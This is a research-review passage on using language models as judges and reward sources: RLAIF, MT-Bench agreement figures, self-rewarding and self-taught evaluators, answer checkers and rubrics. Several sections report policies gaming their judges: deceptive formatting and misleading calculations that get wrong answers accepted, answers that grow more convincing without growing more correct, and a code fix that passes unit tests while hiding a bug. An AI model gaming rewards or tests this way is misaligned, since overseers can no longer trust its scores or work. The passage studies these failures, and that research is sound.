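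Five months later, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of RLAIF came from using a stronger model for the preference labels than for the fine-tuning answers. Developers of open models usually fine-tuned a model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, without the second step, worked as well or better for every base model they tried. On this evidence, the labels mainly passed on the stronger model's ability, and its answers did so just as well. However, the model that supplied the labels or answers usually also graded the results, so its biases could have favoured either method.

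The objection matters less to a developer whose model is already the strongest, since there is no better model to imitate. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this situation. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled summaries for a policy of its own size, people preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large labeller. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model as judge and starting policy, and had it grade each output directly on a scale from 1 to 10. People preferred the result 66% of the time. The judge stayed fixed in these experiments, but other researchers have also tried to improve the judge by training it on its own verdicts.

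### What 80% agreement means

A model that can label training data can also grade finished models. Lambert describes how the methods developers had built to get cheap preference labels were soon used for evaluation too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did the most to justify this second use. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and the researchers compared its verdicts with these votes and with 3,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena.

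"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" defined agreement as the chance that two randomly picked judges, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a changed verdict as a tie. On first-turn questions in MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These results are the source of the common claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time.

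The 85% agreement figure excludes ties, which removes over a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time (chance would give 33%). For the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. So GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as another person did, but neither reached 80% agreement when ties were counted.

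Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models whose answers GPT-4 was comparing, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to a 13-billion-parameter base model that lost about nine in ten comparisons. A judge in reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts by one policy, so the 70% figure is a better guide to its reliability there.

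Agreement with people about chat answers is also weak evidence that a judge can detect mistakes. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, and the two answers to be judged were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer right. It got the correct total, $280, when given the question without the answers. Telling it to solve each problem before judging reduced the failures to 6 in 20. Having it solve the problem separately and then showing it that solution reduced them to 3.

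High agreement can hide this weakness, because if a person and a model both accept the same confident mistake, that counts as a success for the model. When GPT-4 disagreed with a voter, the researchers showed the voter its reasoning, and voters were willing to switch in 34% of cases. The reasoning may have included something the voter had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. *JudgeBench* (2024) avoids the problem by testing judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its prompt told it to write its own answer first.

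### Is there a threshold of capability?

Two studies found that models became better judges gradually as they grew, with no size at which they suddenly became capable enough to break the circle. Lee and colleagues found that three sizes of PaLM 2, from smallest to largest, agreed with people's choices between summaries 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on 438 pairs of answers and also found a steady improvement with size, especially when the models reasoned before choosing. They predicted from the trend that somewhat larger pretrained models would match a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found signs of a similar trend in models' ability to help people evaluate the models' own outputs.

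Models do seem to need some minimum capability before they can label reliably. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested 21 judges with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. When asked which of two responses had more of some attribute, the two smallest judges chose the second response about 80% of the time, whichever order the responses were in. A reward model trained on such labels would learn almost nothing about quality.

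Well above the minimum, size matters less. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human annotators and placed 27 in its top tier. Those that best imitated typical human judgement included models with only 30 to 72 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that training and design mattered more than size. The prompt also matters. Adding eight worked examples to PaLM 2 L's prompt lowered its agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, below what the next smaller model achieved with a better prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) got useful preference labels from a chat model with 13 billion parameters by having it answer the question first and then criticise other answers using its own as a reference.

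How capable a judge must be therefore depends on the task. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people only 62.7% of the time but could still improve a policy's summaries. GPT-4 could match a graduate student's preferences between chat answers and still make mistakes when adding up the prices of books.

Part of the ability to judge is already there after pretraining. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, by showing it a few examples and asking it to answer a prompt and then predict how GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, would grade its answer. GPT-5.4 gave scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper measures how well the predictions fit by

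$$\text{calibration} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{9}\right)^2$$

so a perfect prediction gets 1. The untrained model averaged 0.63 on one test set, which corresponds to missing by a little under two points per score, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others.

The researchers then trained the model on 160 examples, alternating between two steps. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for good answers and accurate predictions, and supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5.4's actual scores adjusted only the predictions. Calibration on the first test set rose to 0.73, with predictions missing by about 1.3 points on average. A more conventional training run with about 5,000 examples reached only 0.68. A Llama model improved in the same way, and the Qwen model's predictions also came closer to the scores of two judges from other companies. So few examples could hardly have taught the model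 what a good answer is, which suggests that it mostly learned to report something it could already detect.

The results before training are less impressive than they look. GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, which the paper compares with 50% for random guessing. But a model that had learned only that most answers get middling scores would also beat random guessing. Throughout, the study measures agreement with other models, not with people.

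### Capability or inheritance?

There are two explanations for how models came to do this labelling. One is that pretraining had already made them capable of judging, and they only needed the right prompt. The other is that RLHF trained people's preferences into the models, which then passed them on in their labels. Zheng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, saying that LLM judges agree with people because RLHF has often trained them to.

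The way to separate these explanations is to remove the human preference labels and see whether the judge still works. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, came close to doing this. They gave a pretrained model a set of unlabelled claims, such as "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B", and searched for the set of true-or-false labels that fitted together best according to the model itself. The search maximises

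$$U = \alpha P - I$$

where $P$ adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives each label after seeing all the others, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If the model has seen "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked true, it gives a higher probability to "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" being true as well. A contradiction would be marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The search starts with a handful of random labels, then adds and corrects labels one at a time. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has arrived at.

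On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, a Llama model trained this way agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% after training on human labels and 65.2% after training on labels from GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result supports the inheritance explanation for commercial chat models, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may have limited it as a judge. The 68.0% result supports the capability explanation, because the pretrained Llama model did slightly better without having learned from any preference labels.

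They also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model trained on 5,000 of the pretrained model's own labels produced an assistant that matched, on average, one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, another Anthropic reward model graded the two assistants. Grading by a new group of people would have been a better test, since that reward model may itself reflect human preferences.

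A task that people do badly can also help tell the explanations apart, because a judge that had only inherited human judgement shouldn't do much better than people. Wen and colleagues used the task of picking which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% right, while the Llama model trained on its own labels got 80%, almost the same as when it trained on the true answers. For this task, at least, the model's ability can't have come from human labellers.

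A capable model can still label by the wrong criterion, though. Wen and colleagues invented a developer who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. More worryingly, the method can find a coherent pattern that isn't the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that every method it tested became less accurate when the data had another prominent feature besides truth, and that most methods labelled by the most prominent feature regardless of the prompt. Someone still has to decide what the labels should mean and check that they do.

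On present evidence, preference labels were not essential to a model's ability to judge, although they shaped the judges that people used. The inheritance explanation could still hold in a weaker form, because pretraining text is full of human judgement, such as book reviews, corrected homework and arguments about whose answer is right. Recent web pages also contain plenty of writing by chatbots trained with RLHF. None of these experiments removed that material. A stricter test would pretrain two models of equal size, one of them on text without reviews, ratings, corrections or chatbot output, and compare them as judges once both could do the underlying tasks equally well. The model trained without that material should judge about as well as the other if the ability to judge comes from being good at the task, and clearly worse if it comes from having read other people's verdicts.

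## Can a model train itself to be a better judge?

A model can train itself to be a better judge, but the gains have been largest where something other than its own opinion determines which verdicts are right. When it learns only from its own opinions, its judging soon stops improving and sometimes gets much worse.

### Three rounds of self-rewarding

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays frozen while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single model to both answer prompts and grade the answers. Grading is itself a form of instruction following, so they hoped that training the model to follow instructions better would also make it a better grader, giving it better labels for the next round.

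The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used 3,200 examples to teach the model to answer and another 1,630 to teach it to grade. A model had written the grades and justifications in the grading set, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each round of self-training then had four steps.

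1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
2. The same model grades each answer out of five, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the software averages the scores.
3. The best and worst answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. The model trains on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model.

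The paper counts training on human examples as the first of its three iterations. After that iteration, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 picks the winner. One round of self-training raised this to 15.38%, and a second raised it to 20.44%. The model's judging improved too. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%.

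Most of the model's skill as a judge had come from people, though. Before training on the 1,630 grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3.

As the win rates improved, the average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, and automatic judges tend to favour length. But the researchers also preferred the later models when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use what it already knew, and they expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness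 of these early methods.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model judge its own judgements as well as its answers, and trained it to produce the better judgements. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 57.7% after the first iteration to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth.

### Labels known by construction

In self-rewarding, mistaken grades go into the training data along with correct ones. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to know the right verdict in advance without asking the judge or a person. Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors over the winter.

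1. A model answers the question.
2. The model changes the question into a related one, such as how to grow basil outdoors in summer, and answers that as well as it can.
3. The software presents both as answers to the original question, in random order. The summer answer may be fluent and accurate, but it won't help someone with a pot on a windowsill, so it should lose.
4. The judge compares the two answers 15 times, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.
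5. The software discards every verdict that favours the summer answer and keeps one of the others at random. If all 15 were wrong, it drops the question.
6. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the reasoning and verdicts they have kept. The improved judge then repeats the process from step 4.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 20,582 questions from real users. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and a different model, Mixtral, wrote the answers and the first round of verdicts. On RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 answer pairs with agreed winners, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts gave 88.7%. The same model trained in a similar way on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations, reached 85.6%.

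The judge trained on human labels still did better in RewardBench's reasoning category, scoring 86.7% to the self-taught judge's 81.0%, even though the researchers had picked the self-taught judge's questions because they called for reasoning. The self-taught judge's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Altered questions probably teach a judge to notice when an answer doesn't address the question, which is less useful when both answers are on topic.

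The method also checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. A judge that chose each verdict by coin toss would get at least one of 15 right on all but about one question in 33,000, and whatever reasoning came with that correct verdict would go into the training data.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

When developers know the right verdict for each pair of answers, judging has a verifiable reward, so they can train a judge by reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to do mathematics. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train LLM judges. It also points out that the reward doesn't take into account any explanation of why one answer is better, even when the training data includes one.

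*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs of responses. About 17,000 came from altered questions, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, and 5,000 paired a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns a consistency reward only if it picks the right answer both times, so it can't earn that reward by always choosing the first. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck each response.

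Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, let their judge, TIR-Judge, write and run Python code. In one example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words. A text-only judge miscounts the poem at 392 words and accepts it, while the judge with Python counts 321 and rejects it. The training data consists of about 26,000 examples. Some have human preference labels, and for others a program checked the answers against a known solution or a rule such as a word limit. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the format is right and any code runs without errors, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict gets nothing.

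A third system, *RLLM* by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, uses a trained judge as the reward model for another model. To train the judge, they had a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 answers to each of a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marked each answer right or wrong, and the judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, earned a reward whenever it gave the same mark.

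| Judge | Source of the labels | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 70 billion parameters | Altered questions and known mathematics answers | PPE Correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 4 billion | Human preferences, known answers and programmed checks | PPE Correctness | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| RLLM's judge, 32 billion | GPT-OSS-120B | Answers of the kind it trained on | 70.3% | 81.1% |

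PPE Correctness is a benchmark built from questions with checkable answers. Its companion, PPE Preference, uses votes from Chatbot Arena. On PPE Preference, the larger J1 judge improved only from 65.9% to 66.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter version improved from 56.4% to 60.3%. For the larger model, at least, learning to spot wrong answers barely helped it predict what people like.

TIR-Judge-Zero learned from its own verdicts rather than a stronger model's. After a round of reinforcement learning, it wrote four verdicts per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones with working code before starting another round. It scored 76.3%, against 71.3% for a version of the same size that had first imitated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xu and colleagues describe this as starting from a base model, but they used released Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions.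 Giving the 4-billion-parameter model a Python interpreter without training it raised its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Code helped with reasoning and with checking instructions, but a judge trained without it did slightly better on chat and safety.

RLLM trained its policy against its judge without an answer key, and the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. The score reached 38.8% with an untrained copy of the policy as judge and 41.9% with the 32-billion-parameter judge before its special training, so this training added only 1.5 percentage points. The trained judge also did slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had labelled its training data, which gave 41.3% when used directly as the judge. Judges trained on other models' answers did not bring this improvement.

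### Where the new information comes from

The LessWrong commenter tested any such scheme by asking where the improvement comes from. For constructed pairs, it comes from knowing which question each answer was written for. Running code adds facts such as the length of a poem.

Known answers seem to help a judge the most. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested a DeepSeek judge with 27 billion parameters, which scored 59.8% on PPE Correctness. Voting over 32 verdicts raised the score to 60.4%, and using a second model to help choose which verdicts to count raised it to 64.7%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 91.6%.

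Voting can make better use of what a model already knows, though it brings in no outside facts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), taking six votes instead of one raised the model's RewardBench score from 87.0% to 89.6%, and DeepSeek used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions during training.

DeepSeek later used a more elaborate version to label mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge had to find the flaws in a proof and predict its score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the prediction was $s'$, the judge earned

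$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This left a loophole, because a judge could give a bad proof the right low score but invent the flaws. So the experts also graded a sample of the judge's criticisms, and a second judge learned from those grades to check whether a reported flaw was real.

With both judges trained, the researchers could label new proofs automatically. The first judge reads each proof many times, and the second votes on whether the flaws the first reports are real. If the votes confirm enough of the readings that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no flaws, it gets a 1. The researchers send doubtful cases to an expert or discard them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with the experts' judgement in quality checks. Experts gave the final model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024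 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

A model can produce labels this way that are better than its typical verdict, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose one reading catches a subtle flaw 20% of the time. If the readings are independent, 16 of them will all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). The judge can then learn to catch in one reading what used to take several. But extra readings can't reveal a flaw that the model never notices.

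Good labels don't help a judge that can't learn from them. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on answers from a policy of the same size. The judge's accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy did no better with the trained judge than with the untrained one.

### When no new information enters

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. The type of failure depends partly on whether the judge stays fixed or changes along with the policy.

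Training with a fixed judge tends to plateau. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (RLSR; Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 7 × 3 − 2. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one. With a carefully worded grading prompt, the trained model improved by about 20%, as much as it did with a program as the judge.

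With three less explicit prompts, the policy learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and the judge's scores drifted away from the true results. Deceptive formatting and misleading calculations fooled small judges, but GPT-4o resisted them with every prompt.

The same Qwen model also wrote its own integration practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, an improvement of 8%, and then stopped improving. Simonds and colleagues suspected that the fixed judge limited further progress, and suggested training the judge and the policy together.

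Training a model on its own verdicts can make its answers worse if too many of those verdicts are wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts about the safety of its answers, and used GPT-5 as a more trusted judge. The model's verdicts initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. The researchers then deliberately flipped some of the correct verdicts. When 80.6% of the verdicts matched GPT-5's, quality rose by only 0.3 percentage points. When 72.1% matched, quality fell by 13.3 points, and when 17.0% matched, it fell to 11.6%. For another model, training became harmful at a different level of agreement.

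Some of this damage came from letting the judge change during training, not from bad labels alone. In the 72.1% case, Zhu and colleagues also ran the training with a frozen judge. After an identical first update, quality fell another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy, but only 0.1 points when it stayed frozen. A developer with no outside check may therefore have to choose between a frozen judge that stops helping and a changing one that can get worse as the policy trains.

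Some training loops use no verdicts and instead reward an answer for matching the model's other answers to the same question. This can work if the most common answer is usually right, but a model can also earn full reward by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and the model mostly settled on one letter for all of them. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this collapse. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the most common answer only as a proposal, which a proof must then confirm.

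A policy can also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing without getting more answers right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had Qwen3 models answer GSM8K problems, judge their own answers and train on the results. The format discouraged reasoning, so the 4-billion-parameter model got only about 20% right. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted about 65% of the wrong answers before a round of training and 89% after it, so the rise wasn't just the judge becoming more lenient. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and a panel of three that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of them. When the policy could reason, and got more than three-quarters of the problems right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy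 was only about 9 to 13 points.

The judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong. Even when prompted to work out the solution and compare, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing a plausible answer kept the judge from using information it already had.

### Is a model's verdict on a model circular?

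In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that better models can't solve this problem, because one model's opinion is not evidence for another's. They divide a system's tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations derive results from observations using fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims.

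Romanchuk and Bondar's argument applies to systems that treat whatever a tool returns as an observation, make no distinction between these classes, and let claims written by models affect which other claims they accept. Suppose one model claims that a task is risky. The system sends the claim to a second model, which it treats as an expert tool, and the second model agrees. The system records this agreement as an observation and treats the claim as established, although neither model has examined any new evidence. A better second model might give a better opinion, but the system would still be treating an opinion as an observation. They conclude that such systems can't avoid circular justification, and that using one language model to judge another is unsound under these conditions.

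They prove that a claim of one kind helps to settle another claim of the same kind, and "circular" is too strong a word for that. One witness's statement can support another's if the witnesses didn't copy each other. The important question is whether the judge and the policy make the same mistakes, which experiments can measure. Zhou found some overlap between judges. All three on the panel accepted the same 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

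The objection also applies to some recipes more than others. It doesn't apply to the labels that J1 and TIR-Judge get from known mathematics answers or word counts, because the known answers don't come from the judge and the word counts are computed. Romanchuk and Bondar accept such cases, since their remedy is to label each tool by its class and stop counting generators' claims as observations. It is less clear whether the objection applies to labels made by altering questions. A model writes both answers, and the label depends on the assumption that an answer to a different question is usually worse. That assumption isn't the judge's opinion, but it isn't an observation or a proven rule either.

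RLLM's labels come from another language model, so the objection fully applies to them. Yet the policy trained with the resulting judge got more competition problems right, as measured against known answers. A judge can therefore be useful even if its verdicts lack the kind of justification that Romanchuk and Bondar require. They could fairly reply that only the known answers give us a reason to trust the judge. This reply matters most for work that has no answer key, such as research plans or condolence letters. Trust in a self-trained judge of such work has to rest on comparing its verdicts with people's, or on the hope that skill at judging mathematics carries over.

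## How far can answer checkers and written rubrics replace judgement?

An answer checker can replace a judge completely when someone has already decided what counts as a correct answer. For open-ended work, a written rubric can break the judging into small yes-or-no questions, which a weaker model can often answer, but someone still has to choose the questions.

### Rewards from a program

A verifiable reward comes from a check that requires no judgement of quality, such as comparing a final answer with a known one or running code against test cases (unit tests). For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows logically from earlier ones.

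DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME made this kind of reward famous in January 2025. The rules rewarded only correct answers and putting the reasoning inside certain tags, yet the policy learned to write more, recheck its steps and try alternatives. DeepSeek used no learned judge for these tasks because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, policies tend to exploit such judges in large-scale training.

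An answer checker avoids the circle because it doesn't have to solve the problem. It only compares the policy's answer with one that somebody worked out earlier. The policy does need some skill, because it learns nothing about solving a problem it always gets wrong. R1-Zero's base model could already solve some problems because it had been pretrained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was trained without a learned judge, but it may have benefited indirectly from models trained with one.

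### What a checker misses

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid method that gives the right answer, 1/4, so a program that compares only final answers would give it full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that rewards based only on final answers carry no information about the reasoning. It describes work that adds rubrics to penalise unsound steps.

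Bad code can also pass unit tests. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give an example from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Saving certain figures crashed the program because one part supplied an empty value where another expected a renderer, the component that does the drawing. A model's fix returned a dummy box of zero size whenever the renderer was missing, which passed every test but only hid the fault.

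A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

Most requests have no answer key, and R1-Zero's other results suggest what training only on checkable tasks leaves out. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it won 24.7% of comparisons, while the finished R1 won 87.6%. The improvement came partly from more fine-tuning and partly from a return to learned judges. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

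### Turning a judgement into a checklist

Suppose someone writes: "My father is 71 and takes a blood thinner. His nose has been bleeding for five minutes. What should he do?" A rubric for this question might have five criteria, each weighted by importance. An LLM judge reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to lean forward and pinch the soft part of his nose for 10 to 15 minutes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
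| Tells him to go to hospital if it is still bleeding after that | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the blood thinner makes bleeding harder to stop | 4 | Yes | No |
| Warns him not to stop the medicine without asking a doctor | 3 | Yes | No |
| Does not tell him to tilt his head back | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 13/20 = 0.65 |

The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

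$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An answer key is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion.

The judge's job is now easier because it only has to check whether the answer mentions the hospital, without determining when a nosebleed becomes dangerous. But Answer A wins here despite omitting what may be the most important instruction. Setting the weights is a medical judgement, since raising that instruction's weight from 5 to 8 would put B ahead, 0.70 to 0.65.

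In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics like this to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, usually working from a reference answer. The researchers tried adding up the weights as above, and also showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score out of ten. The single score worked better overall, so the most successful version still left the judge to weigh the criteria.

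The medical models were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on scores out of ten that the same judge gave without a rubric. A smaller experiment, with 1,000 of the conversations held out for testing, helps explain the gain.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Trained policy's score |
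|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Just showing the judge a good answer produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement, so much of a rubric's value seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Fine-tuning on the experts' answers, without any judge, gave only 20.4%.

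GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had only learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have looked better than it was. The science results are harder to explain that way. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, training with rubrics gave a 7% relative gain over training with a judge that had no rubric.

The criteria have to fit the question. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for every prompt, with items such as "response is concise", the policy did worse because the list left out what mattered for each question. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that rubrics written by people for a specific question were better for separating good answers from bad ones.

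### Making the criteria harder

Experts take a long time to write a separate rubric for every question. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated this work for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction-following.

1. A model reads the question and an example answer, then writes criteria according to set principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion.
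2. Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this separately. A model then merges their lists and resolves any conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how fast the code handles an unusual input.

The third step deals with a problem that appears as the policy improves: once all its answers satisfy every criterion, they get equal scores, which gives GRPO no training signal. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a reward most needs to be accurate among the best answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so it becomes more important to tell excellent answers from good ones, and errors in ranking the worst answers soon stop mattering. In Li and colleagues' tests, the harder criteria raised a policy's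 HealthBench score from 65.0 to 66.2 and its score on another medical test from 75.6 to 79.5.

Their full recipe raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The low starting point exaggerates the gain, since a base model has barely learned to answer questions. Qwen's own post-trained version of the same model scored 46.7 without extended reasoning. The recipe also began with fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-5.1, but reinforcement learning against the rubrics reached 66.2 by itself, so the fine-tuning added little to the final score.

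### How capable must the grader be?

Li and colleagues compared models' verdicts with people's on 940 criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.58 and a 30-billion-parameter model 0.74, while models of 120 and 235 billion parameters did only slightly better, reaching at most 0.80. The F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed yeses, was 0.81 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.90 for the 30-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the capability threshold for reliable grading is around 30 billion parameters.

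The paper's own training results fit this threshold poorly, because the larger gain came above it. HealthBench scores were 60.3 for a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter grader, 62.3 with a 30-billion-parameter grader, and 66.4 with a 235-billion-parameter grader.

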